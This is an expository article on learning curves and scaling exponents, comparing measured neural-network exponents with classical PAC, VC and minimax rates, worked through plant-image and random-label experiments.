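# Generalisation error and sample size: do classical learning rates explain neural scaling exponents?

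## Learning curves, sample size and scaling exponents

A learning curve gives the error of a trained model on new data as a function of the number of training examples, n. Theorems from statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics that took shape in the 1970s, guarantee that for many learners this error falls at least as fast as 1/n or 1/√n. The error of neural networks also falls as a power of n, but usually a much smaller one. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. The two literatures often use the same words for different quantities, so it helps to define what each measures before asking whether the theory can explain these exponents.

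A neural network combines simple linear and nonlinear transformations, and training adjusts their coefficients, called parameters, step by step to reduce the error on the training examples. In *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify a plant's species from a photograph. A robotic camera had taken and labelled pictures of nine crops and weeds common in Manitoba. The researchers set aside 900 pictures for testing and built training sets of increasing size from another 90,000. The smallest set held ten pictures of each species, and each larger set contained all the smaller ones. They trained the same type of network five times on each set, starting from random weights, and averaged the errors on the test pictures.

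*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines a learning curve formally. The data source is an unknown probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), here a picture and its species. A training set consists of n independent draws from P, and n is the sample size. A loss function scores a single prediction. It may be 0 for the right species and 1 for a wrong one, or it may be the cross-entropy, which grows as the probability that the model gave to the right answer shrinks. The generalisation error of a trained model is its average loss over pairs drawn from P. A learner is the procedure that turns a training set into a model. Its learning curve is the model's generalisation error as a function of n, averaged over all possible training sets of size n.

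Nobody can compute this average exactly, because P is unknown. The plant experiment estimates it, but the estimate is coarse at low error rates, where 1% amounts to nine test pictures. The five repetitions average out the randomness of training but not the random choice of pictures for the small training sets, because they all used the same nested series of sets.

"Learning curve" can also mean a plot of error against the number of training steps on a fixed dataset, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, warns that a claim about the shape of a learning curve is meaningless unless the horizontal axis is specified. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, points out that the two plots coincide, up to a change of scale, when training uses each example only once and the model and batch size stay fixed. Some large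 language models are trained in nearly this way.

Some error remains however much data the learner gets. A young barley plant may look just like young wheat, and then no classifier can always be right. In text, several next words are usually possible, so a language model that predicts the next word cannot bring its loss below the entropy of the text. The irreducible loss is what remains with unlimited data and an unlimited model. Excess error is the generalisation error minus the lowest error attainable, but "attainable" can mean by any predictor at all or by the best model in the class from which the learner chooses. Novikov splits the larger quantity into two parts:

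excess error over any predictor = (best in class − best possible) + (trained model − best in class)

The approximation error comes from the limits of the function class, so more data does not reduce it while the class stays fixed. The estimation error shrinks as n grows. Classical theorems mostly concern the estimation error, whereas a curve fitted to a network's test loss includes both.

### Power laws and the cost of halving the error

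Over a middle range of sample sizes, many measured curves fit the formula

error(n) ≈ E + A·n^(−α)

where E is the floor, A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Moving E to the left-hand side and taking logarithms gives

log(error(n) − E) = log A − α·log n

which is the equation of a straight line in log n. On a plot with logarithmic axes the excess error therefore descends along a straight line, and α is the steepness of the descent. An improvement that multiplies the excess error by 0.8 at every sample size changes A and slides the line down without tilting it.

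For the plants, Beck and colleagues fitted such a line (without a floor) from 900 pictures upward. They found an α of about 0.62 for the error rate and 0.58 for the cross-entropy, so ten times as many pictures cut the error rate by a factor of about four. Below 900 pictures, the curve did not yet follow the line. Hestness and colleagues describe three regions: a small-data region where the model does little better than guessing, the power-law region, and a region where the curve flattens as the error approaches its floor. The plant classifier did not reach the third region.

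The exponent fixes the price of progress. If k times as much data halves the excess error, then A·(kn)^(−α) = ½·A·n^(−α), so k^α = 2 and

k = 2^(1/α)

Both A and the starting size drop out.

| α | Data needed to halve the excess error | Excess error left after doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 71% |
| 0.35 | about 7 times | 78% |
| 0.07 | about 20,000 times | 95% |

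Starting from 900 plant pictures, halving the generalisation error takes a total of about 2,800 pictures if α is 0.62. If α is 0.07, it would take 18 million, and halving the error a second time would take 20,000 times as many again.

At the bottom of the table, the data requirement is also very sensitive to α. Raising α from 0.07 to 0.10 cuts the requirement from 20,000 times to about 1,000, and researchers do not know α that precisely. Beck and colleagues fitted their power law in two standard ways and got values up to 8% apart; at 0.07, that difference would change the data requirement by a factor of two. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, fitted the floor, the constant and the exponent together and found each of them unstable under small changes in the measurements, even where the curve fitted very well.

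Leaving out the error floor distorts the exponent more. The slope of the raw error on logarithmic axes is α times the share of the error that is still reducible, so if half of the error is irreducible, the apparent exponent is half the true one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that some published exponents are substantially too small for this reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the power law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental regimes.

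The exponent depends on the training data as well as the network. When Beck and colleagues mislabelled 5% of the training images and left the test images unchanged, α for classification error fell by 0.24, to about 0.38. At that exponent, halving the error takes more than six times as much data, instead of three times.

### Bounds, minimax rates and curves

The statement "error falls as 1/√n" can refer to a learning curve, an upper bound or a minimax rate. A learning curve describes one learner's error on one data source as n grows. The most relevant upper bound here is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, a function of n that the error stays below with high probability, whatever the source. The minimax rate describes the best error that any learner can guarantee over a whole class of problems. At each n, it is set by the learner with the smallest error on its own worst source.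 No upper bound that holds for the whole class can fall faster than this rate, but any particular source may be easier.

A small calculation shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the plant classifier already knows its nine species, and a tenth, rare one makes up a share p of all pictures. Suppose also that a single example is enough to learn it. The classifier errs only when the new picture shows the rare species and none of the n training pictures did, which has probability

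p·(1 − p)^n

For any fixed p, this error falls exponentially with n. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, it is about 4 in 10 million. But a guarantee for every source has to cover the worst p for each n, which is 1/(n + 1). The error there is about 0.37/n, or about 4 in 10,000 at n = 1,000. The lowest bound that covers every source therefore falls only as 1/n.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, criticise the PAC model mainly for describing only the upper envelope of the learning curves. They note that observing a PAC rate in an experiment would require repeating the measurement on many data sources and keeping only the worst error at each sample size. Experimenters instead fix the source and vary n. Viering and Loog add that a curve only has to stay below its bound and may fluctuate as it falls. A bound that falls as 1/√n therefore does not by itself predict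 a curve that falls as 1/√n.

For neural networks, by contrast, the measured curves are flatter than the classical bounds. The two are compatible over a limited range of sample sizes. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1,000/√n rules nothing out until n passes a million, and a curve following n^(−0.07) would not reach the bound until about ten million examples. Beyond that point the curve would have to steepen if the theorem's assumptions held. In practice they often stop holding first, because engineers enlarge the network as the data grow, and a theorem about one fixed class of models then no longer covers the whole curve. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe much of the recent theory as having given up rigorous worst-case bounds in favour of accurate predictions of average behaviour, which is closer to what a learning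 curve records.

### Adding data and adding parameters

The size of the network has a scaling exponent of its own. A common formula for the loss of a language model, which *Fast and Simplex* (2025) takes over from earlier work by Hoffmann and colleagues, is in the present notation

loss(n, M) = E + A·n^(−α) + B·M^(−a)

where M is the number of parameters, α the data exponent and a the size exponent. Nothing forces the two exponents to be equal. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the size exponent of their models at about 0.076, which means that doubling the parameters, with ample data, multiplies the loss by 0.95.

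If model size M stays fixed, more data can reduce the loss only to E + B·M^(−a). On a plot against n alone, that plateau looks exactly like irreducible loss. In the speech recognition experiments of Hestness and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. Fixing M can also change the slope. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) report that when a network of fixed size is near its plateau, the remaining gap shrinks as 1/n, an exponent of 1, even where the same kind of network improves far more slowly while data are scarce.

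The plant pictures give a case where fewer adjustable parameters help at first. Beck and colleagues took a network that had already learned from another image collection, froze all of it except the output layer, and so reduced the trainable parameters from 23.5 million to 18,000. It did better than the full network on small training sets and worse beyond roughly 9,000 pictures. (The comparison changes two things at once, since the smaller learner also had the benefit of earlier training.)

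### Two questions about the exponents

It is unclear whether known theory can explain the measured exponents. Hutter observes that models with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically yield an exponent of 1/2 or 1 once the data outnumber the parameters, and conjectures that any smaller exponent requires data of unbounded complexity. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues wrote in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (February 2026) that no earlier theory could predict the exponent of any modern language model, and proposed a formula. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (May 2026) still lists as an open question which properties of the data, the task or the architecture give rise to power laws.

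The other question is whether a theory that does give the right number says anything particular to neural networks. That calls for other learners to compare them with. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training point; in Alignment Newsletter's *Theoretical models that predict scaling laws* it stands in for a network that has learned a piecewise constant function. A lookup table is cruder still, and recalls only the exact cases it has stored. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training points,

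f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

where the similarity function K is fixed in advance and training sets only the weights c. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) connects this family to neural networks: Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the layers of a suitably scaled network become infinitely wide, its training turns into that of a kernel method whose K no longer changes. In networks of ordinary width K does change during training, as the network forms its own internal representation of the data. This is feature learning, and fixed kernels lack it.

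*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the leading hypothesis: the exponents reflect the statistical structure of the data rather than the learning algorithm alone, though they can also depend on whether the network learns features. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) contrasts this with a newer view, in which generic mechanisms fix the exponents and the details of the data affect only the constants. The shape of a curve will not show which view is right, since Novikov shows that very different mechanisms produce power laws of the same form. Running other learners on the same data is a more informative test. If nearest neighbours or a fixed kernel improve with the same exponent as the network, the explanation for that exponent is not specific to neural networks.

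## Worst-case theorems: why error falls as 1/n or 1/√n

The rates 1/n and 1/√n both follow from short calculations about a learner that picks one model from a finite list H, which contains |H| models. The learner sees n independent examples and returns a model that makes the fewest mistakes on them, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. The rate depends largely on what one assumes about the best model in H. The realisable case assumes that some model in H makes no errors, and the agnostic case drops that assumption.

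### When some model makes no errors

In the realisable case the learner can always find a model that fits all n examples. The danger is that a bad model also fits them by luck. A model with error of at least ε labels a random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, so it labels all n correctly with probability at most

(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn)

For ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000 this is about 4 in 100,000. But H may contain a great many bad models, and one lucky one is enough to mislead the learner. The union bound covers all of them: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Some bad model therefore fits all the examples with probability at most |H|·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

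error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Lecture notes from the University of Washington present this as the most basic bound on sample size. It holds for any data source and for any way of choosing among the models that fit.

The bound depends on |H| only through its logarithm, so the list can be enormous. Suppose 1,000 bits are enough to describe any model in H. Then |H| is at most 2^1000, a number with 302 digits, but ln|H| is at most 693. With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error is (693 + 3)/100,000, or about 0.007, where the 3 comes from requiring 95% confidence.

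### When every model makes errors

In the agnostic case, a perfect fit may not exist, and the learner has to compare error rates. A model's training error is an average of n outcomes, each 0 or 1, and it fluctuates around the true error. For a single model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the fluctuation:

P(|training error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

This does not apply directly to the model that the learner returns, because the learner chose it by looking at the same examples. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, gets around the problem in the standard way, by requiring the gap to be small for every model in H at once. The union bound again multiplies the failure probability by |H|, and solving for ε gives

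|training error − true error| ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2n))

For the 1,000-bit class this is √(697/200,000), or about 0.059. A model with a training error of 10% then has a true error between about 4% and 16%. Training error may understate the returned model's true error by 0.059 and overstate that of the best model in the class by the same amount, so the returned model's true error can exceed the best model's by up to 0.118. Reducing the gap from 0.059 to 0.007, the figure for the realisable case, would take about 7 million examples instead of 100,000.

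### Why noise costs a square root

In the realisable case, where some model makes no mistakes, a single mistake rules a model out, and a model with 1% error makes its first mistake on the 100th example on average. With noisy labels even the best model makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare two models' mistake counts to judge which has the lower true error rate.

Suppose two models disagree on 20% of inputs. Only the first is right on 10.5% of all inputs, and only the second on the other 9.5%, so their true errors differ by one percentage point. After 100 examples, the better model is ahead by one mistake on average, but the standard deviation of this lead is about 4.5. After 10,000 examples, the average lead is 100 and the standard deviation is about 45. The average lead grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation in proportion to √n, and they are equal at n = 2,000. For a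 difference of ε instead of 0.01, they are equal at n = 0.2/ε². An accuracy of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, which means that ε falls as 1/√n.

Error can fall as slowly as 1/√n even when the labels are not random. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that follow a fixed rule from outside the class. In its hardest cases, a slightly biased coin flip permanently sets the label of each input in a large set of individually rare inputs. A learner that hardly ever sees the same input twice cannot tell such a rule from noise. If two models in the class can disagree on infinitely many inputs, the learner still needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, as Ben-David and Urner showed in 2014. If no two models disagree on more than K inputs, memorising labels helps, and roughly K^(1/3)/ε examples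 are enough for a class of given complexity. So the 1/√n rate may reflect a class that cannot express the true rule, even when the labels contain no mistakes. This could well be the case for photographs, since a sharp picture usually leaves little doubt about what it shows.

### Infinite classes

Most classes of interest contain infinitely many models, which makes ln|H| infinite. Infinitely many straight lines can divide a plane, for instance, but on any finite set of points most of them produce the same labels as some other line. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, V, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For lines in a plane, V is 3. Lines can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot label any four points in all sixteen. In a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The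 number of parameters does not determine V. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of the sine curves sin(wx), which have a single adjustable parameter, w, and an infinite VC dimension.

To extend the realisable bound, imagine a second set of n examples that exists only for the sake of the proof. A model with error above ε that happens to fit the real training set will usually make at least εn/2 mistakes on the imaginary one. Now pair up the examples in the two sets and, for each pair, flip a coin to decide whether they trade places. Since all the examples come from the same source, trading places changes no probabilities. But all of the εn/2 mistakes must end up in the imaginary set, and the chance of that is at most 2^(−εn/2). Only 2n points now matter, so the union bound can run over the distinct labellings of those points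 instead of over all models. With G(2n) for the largest number of labellings that the class can give to 2n points, a further set of University of Washington notes arrives at

error ≤ (2/n)·log₂(2·G(2n)/δ)

A combinatorial lemma limits G(n) to (en/V)^V once n is at least V, so the number of labellings grows at most as a power of n instead of exponentially. For lines in a plane and n = 1,000, the 2,000 points have at most about 6 billion labellings, out of 2^2000 possible. With δ = 0.05, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 7.6%. In general, this bound falls in proportion to (V/n)·ln(n/V).

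The agnostic case is similar. In Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization*, the probability that any model's training and true errors differ by more than ε is at most 4·G(2n)·e^(−nε²/8). Solving for ε gives √(V/n) times the square root of a logarithm. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) reports that a finer argument removes the logarithm.

### Matching lower bounds and the logarithmic factor

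No learner can improve on these rates in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, proves that for every learner and every n above V/2, there is a realisable data source on which the error exceeds (V − 1)/(32n) with probability greater than 1/100. Without the realisability requirement, every learner has some source on which its excess error is at least √(V/(320n)) with probability at least 1/64.

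The proof for the realisable case resembles the example of the rare plant species. It takes V points that the class can label in every way, puts nearly all the probability on one of them and spreads about V/(4n) over the rest. The training set then has an appreciable chance of missing at least half of the rare points, and the learner can only guess their labels because every labelling is possible. As in the plant example, the worst source changes with n. When n is at most V/2, some realisable source leads to an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, so a class of infinite VC dimension has no guarantee that covers all sources.

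A factor of ln(n/V) still separated the upper and lower bounds in the realisable case. For some classes, a learner that returns just any model that fits the examples really does pay this factor. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it by letting many models vote, building on work by Hans Simon. To see why voting helps, suppose that model A errs on a share r of inputs, and train model B on a separate set of n examples. About rn of those examples fall where A errs, so within that region B's error is at most about (V/(rn))·ln(rn/V). Both models err together on a share of inputs equal to r times this:

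r·(V/(rn))·ln(rn/V) = (V/n)·ln(rn/V)

Since r is about (V/n)·ln(n/V), the remaining logarithm is ln(ln(n/V)), which is much smaller. Hanneke's learner applies the step recursively to overlapping parts of the data until no logarithm is left.

Simpler optimal learners followed. In 2023 Kasper Green Larsen proved that bagging, a common technique that takes a vote among models trained on random resamples of the data, is also optimal. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) showed in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that a majority vote of three models, each trained on a separate third of the data, is enough. "Optimal" refers to how the bound depends on n, V and δ, not to its constant. The constant in their theorem is 10 million, so even for V = 10 the bound does not drop below 1 until n passes 100 million.

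The logarithm has little effect on the exponent. On logarithmic axes, the steepness of (V/n)·ln(n/V) is 1 − 1/ln(n/V), which is already 0.86 when n is a thousand times V.

### Exponents between 1/2 and 1

A single formula connects the two rates. Let L* be the error of the best model in the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, construct a learner for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

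excess error ≤ C·(√(L*·(V + ln(1/δ))/n) + (V + ln(1/δ))/n)

where C is a (very large) constant. Up to constants, no learner can do better at any value of L*. Merely minimising the training error falls short by a factor of √(ln(1/L*)), as Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, had shown. If L* is zero, only the 1/n term remains. If L* is 1% and V + ln(1/δ) is 1,000, the terms are equal at n = 100,000. Below that size the bound falls roughly as 1/n, and above it roughly as 1/√n. A small amount of unavoidable error therefore flattens the guarantee only once there is a lot of data.

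The rate also depends on how close the labels come to a coin flip. Massart and Nédélec consider labels that are wrong a quarter of the time at every input. L* is then 25%, yet the best learner's excess error falls as 1/n, up to a logarithm, provided that the class contains the best possible classifier. Suppose that at every input the probability of label 1 differs from one half by at least γ. A model that disagrees with the best classifier on a share q of inputs then has an excess error of at least 2γq, so a model with excess error ε can disagree with it on at most a share ε/(2γ) of inputs. The random fluctuation in the comparison comes only from inputs where the two disagree, and its standard deviation is at most about √(q/n), or √(ε/(2γn)). This drops below ε once n exceeds 1/(2γε), so the excess error falls as 1/n. The earlier example with two models needed 1/ε² examples because the disagreement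 stayed at 20% however small ε became.

Real labels are often closest to a coin flip near a boundary, where a blurred photograph might show either of two things. The Tsybakov noise condition allows for such inputs but limits how many there are. It requires the share of inputs whose label probability lies within t of one half to be at most a constant times t^(s/(1−s)), for some s between 0 and 1. A model with excess error ε can then disagree with the best classifier on at most about ε^s of inputs, and the comparison becomes reliable when

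√(ε^s/n) = ε, that is, ε = n^(−1/(2−s))

The exponent 1/(2 − s) rises from 1/2 when s is close to 0 to 1 when s is close to 1. If the label probability passes smoothly through one half at a boundary, and inputs are spread evenly around that boundary, the share of inputs whose label probability is within t of one half is proportional to t. This makes s equal to 1/2 and the exponent 2/3. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, proved that the optimal rate is exactly (V/n)^(1/(2−s)) for fixed δ, removing a logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds that had remained for twenty years.

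These noise conditions assume that the best possible classifier belongs to the class. According to *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019), fast rates are still possible under suitable noise when this assumption fails, but the learner may then have to return a model from outside the class.

### Why an exponent of 0.1 needs another source

With a fixed, finite V, all of these guarantees have exponents of at least 1/2. If a learner minimises training error, its excess error over the best in its class therefore cannot keep falling as slowly as n^(−0.1). When a network's error falls with an exponent of 0.1 over several orders of magnitude in n, the cause must lie outside the theorem.

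Measured error may fall more slowly than these rates because networks grow along with their training data. If the VC dimension V grows as n^0.8, then √(V/n) falls as n^(−0.1), but that exponent comes from the engineers' choice of sizes, not from the theorem. The class may also have infinite VC dimension, as the class of all smooth functions does, in which case rates can depend on the dimension of the data and be much slower. The loss may matter too, because the theorems here concern the share of wrong answers (or another bounded loss), whereas researchers usually measure language models by cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. Finally, the training sets of ordinary networks are too small for the bound to restrict anything.

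### Millions of parameters and 50,000 examples

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of the Inception image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. The network has 1,649,402 parameters. If each takes 32 bits, the class contains at most 2^52,780,864 models, and ln|H| is about 36.6 million. The agnostic bound on the gap between training and true error is then

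√(36,600,000/100,000) ≈ 19

Learning theorists call any bound above 1 vacuous because it rules nothing out. Lowering this bound to 0.1 would take 1.8 billion photographs. Storing the parameters more coarsely, at one bit each, still gives a bound of 3.4, and the bound falls below 1 only at less than a tenth of a bit per parameter. Sutherland does a similar calculation for a 100-megabyte network and finds that a guarantee within 20 percentage points, at only 50% confidence, takes about 28 billion examples.

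As Sutherland notes, this calculation treats two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter as if their errors were unrelated. Using VC dimension avoids this problem but does not help enough here. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can fit any labelling of n points if it has 2n weights plus one for each input coordinate. Their cropped photographs have 2,352 input values, so a two-layer network with as many weights as the Inception model could fit any labelling of about 823,000 points. Its VC dimension V is at least that large, so with 50,000 training images √(V/n) is at least 4. Since 50,000 is also less than half of V, for any learner there is a realisable source on which it may well get at least an eighth of new cases wrong.

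### The random-label experiment

The Inception network has more than two layers, and a theorem about what some network can represent does not show what training will find. Zhang and colleagues tested what training finds by replacing the label of every training photograph with a random one and training the network with the same settings as before. Nothing in the pictures could then help predict the labels of new ones.

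| Training labels | Accuracy on training set | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

These figures are for training without weight decay or altered copies of the pictures, two common precautions against overfitting. Using both raised test accuracy on true labels only to 89.05%. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones by a small constant factor, and the network also fitted pictures of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network trained on random labels reached 95.2% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, where guessing gives 0.1%.

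A guarantee that depends only on the class, the learner and n must hold for both rows of the table. With random labels, the gap between training and test error was 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least about 90 points. The same bound applies with true labels, where the actual gap is only 14 points. VC dimension therefore can't explain the smaller gap, and neither can Rademacher complexity, a related measure of how well a class can fit random labels. The theorems are still correct. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a small class is necessary for a guarantee over all sources, but a learner may do well on a particular source without one.

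The experiment has since prompted bounds that also depend on the trained model or the data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the non-vacuous bounds to a 2017 paper by Dziugaite and Roy. *Requential Coding* (2026) obtains bounds for language models that tighten as the model grows.

Other learners besides neural networks can fit any set of training labels exactly and still predict well. Zhang and colleagues showed this for kernel methods. On CIFAR-10, with true labels and no precautions against overfitting, a standard kernel had a test error of 46% when applied to the raw pixels and 17% when applied to the output of random, untrained image filters. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Mikhail Belkin and co-workers argued in 2018 that classical bounds could hardly explain the success of kernel methods either. In 2019 Belkin's group described "double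 descent" in networks, decision trees and ensembles of models. As the model grows, test error falls, rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training set perfectly, and then falls again.

Most explanations since then hold that training favours simple models among the many that fit perfectly. For linear models, the usual training method provably finds the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, which is one sense of simplicity. But small weights do not reliably indicate low error. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits before applying such a method, the square root of that sum rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to its error on new data, whereas VC theory includes such a theorem for the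 size of a class of models.

Later work also found that networks do more with random labels than store them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks trained first on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and then on fresh pictures, some with real labels. The earlier training often helped because the networks had learned properties of the images, whereas a lookup table of random labels would have had nothing useful to carry over. Under some conditions, the earlier training hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

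## Theorems about individual data sources and growing model classes

In the example of the rare plant species, the error fell exponentially on each source, but the lowest bound that holds for all the sources fell only as 1/n. In the 1990s András Antos and Gábor Lugosi pointed out that some model classes behave the same way. Their VC dimension V can be arbitrarily large, which gives a worst-case bound proportional to V/n, but the error still falls exponentially on every realisable source. In *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) quote Antos and Lugosi's complaint that the source with the largest error "may be different for each n", so the bound traces only the upper envelope of the curves.

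### Three possible rates

To describe individual curves, Bousquet and colleagues fix the source first and then let n grow. They call a class learnable at rate R if one learner has an error of at most C·R(cn) on every realisable source, where the constants C and c may depend on the source. They prove that for every class with at least three models, the best rate is exponential, or it is 1/n, or learning can be arbitrarily slow. In the last case, for any function that tends to zero, however slowly, every learner has some source on which it does no better than that function at infinitely many sample sizes.

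Finite classes are in the exponential group. For the 1,000-bit class, 100,000 examples guarantee an error of at most 0.7% on any source. If every imperfect model has an error of at least 1% on a particular source, the probability that any of them fits all n examples is at most 2^1000·0.99^n. At n = 100,000 this is less than 1 in 10^135, so any model that fits is almost certainly perfect. The rate of exponential decay depends on the gap in error between the best model and the next best. Viering and Loog describe a similar result in which the curve turns back into a power law as that gap shrinks to zero.

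Models that classify numbers by a cut-off illustrate the difference between the first two groups. Each model gives label 1 to numbers at or above its cut-off and label 0 to the rest. A simple learner estimates the cut-off as the smallest number with label 1 in the training data. If the inputs are whole numbers, the source has a smallest number with label 1 that it can produce. Once that number appears in training, the learner makes no more mistakes, so the error falls exponentially, as with the rare species. If the inputs are real numbers spread evenly over an interval, there is no such smallest number. The closest example above the cut-off is typically about 1/n of the interval away, so the error falls as 1/n, and no learner can beat that rate on every source. The VC dimension is 1 in both cases.

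The class of all labellings of the whole numbers is in the third group. One number's label gives no information about any other's, so the learner can only guess on numbers it has not seen. A data source can spread its probability over so many rare numbers that the total probability of unseen numbers shrinks arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows.

The group a class belongs to depends on a game. An adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary declares the prediction wrong. At least one model in the class must always agree with all the labels declared so far. With real-valued cut-offs, the game can go on for ever, because the adversary can keep naming the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off could still lie. With whole-number cut-offs, the learner predicts 0 for the first input and the adversary has to declare a 1, which leaves only finitely many cut-offs,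 so the game must end. Exponential learning is possible exactly when the adversary cannot play for ever. In a version that is harder for the adversary, it names k inputs at once in round k, and all 2^k labellings of them must still be possible. Arbitrarily slow learning is unavoidable exactly when the adversary can play this version for ever.

An infinite VC dimension does not rule out fast learning. Suppose the inputs are divided into groups of 1, 2, 3 and more points, and each model labels some subset of a single group as 1 and every other input as 0. The class can label any one group in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite. But the first example with label 1 identifies the group, and only finitely many models are then consistent with the data.

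### Where an exponent of 0.1 fits

No class has n^(−0.1) as its best rate. In the first two groups, a suitable learner's error is eventually below some multiple of 1/n on every realisable source. A curve that kept an exponent of 0.1 forever would therefore have to come from the third group or from an unsuitable learner. Unsuitable learners are easy to find. For example, Bousquet and colleagues construct a class that is learnable exponentially fast, but on which a learner that minimises training error can be arbitrarily slow if it chooses badly among the models that fit. In the third group, the theorem does not distinguish between a source that gives an exponent of 0.1 and one that gives 0.3. In Hutter's lookup-table model, for example, small exponents result from the assumed frequencies of rare inputs.

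Measured curves are also finite, and over a finite range a sum of exponentials can pass for a power law. Suppose that a task has many parts, that the error on each part falls as e^(−rn), and that the speeds r follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. As Novikov notes, the mixture is then a power law. Its formula is

average of e^(−rn) = (1 + n/b)^(−a)

With a = 0.1, the exponent is 0.1. If the number of parts is large but finite, the curve approximately follows this formula until only the slowest part matters, and then it falls exponentially. A measured power law therefore does not show which group the class belongs to.

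The three-way division assumes that the class contains models with error arbitrarily close to zero. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the division from two labels to any fixed number.

The 2023 analysis separates the part of the curve that depends on the source from the part that does not. It introduces a new dimension, here D, which is never larger than V. If D is finite, the best achievable error satisfies

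c₁·D/n ≤ error ≤ c₂·D/n + C·e^(−cn)

where c₁ and c₂ are the same for all classes and sources, and only C and c depend on the source. The upper bound holds for one particular learner on every realisable source. The lower bound means that every learner has a fixed source on which its error is at least that large at infinitely many sample sizes. If D is zero, only the exponential term remains. For linear classifiers, Antos and Lugosi had already shown that the lower bound is proportional to the number of input coordinates, so here the worst-case rate does describe individual curves. For the best learner, a long stretch with an exponent of 0.1 is possible only while the exponential term is still large. How long that lasts depends on C and c, which the theorem leaves open.

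### Average curves for a fixed number of parameters

Around 1990, researchers using methods from statistical physics calculated typical learning curves instead of bounds. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, found these forms for large n:

| Labels | Model's output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, one correct parameter setting | A label | a/n |
| No noise, correct settings fill a volume | A label | a/n² |
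| Noisy | A label | a/√n |
| Noisy | A probability | c + a/n |

The first two forms follow from an argument about a learner that picks at random among all parameter settings that fit the data. With M parameters and one correct setting, n examples confine each parameter to a window of width about 1/n, so the volume of settings that still fit is proportional to n^(−M). The next example removes a share of about M/n of this volume, which is the probability that a random pick gets that example wrong. If the correct settings fill a volume v, the settings that fit have a volume of about v + b/n. The next example then removes a volume of only about b/n², which gives the second form. Amari also proved, in *A universal theorem on learning curves*, that for noiseless two-class problems the predictive entropy, the learner's average uncertainty about the next label, falls as M/n for any architecture.

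For noisy labels and models that output probabilities, Viering and Loog report a cross-entropy of E + M/(2n) for maximum likelihood and Bayesian learning, where E is again the irreducible loss. The training loss is E − M/(2n). Alignment Newsletter sketches why the exponent is 1. Random sampling shifts the trained parameters by about 1/√n. The first-order effects of shifts in opposite directions cancel, so the remaining effect on the loss is proportional to the square of the shift, or 1/n.

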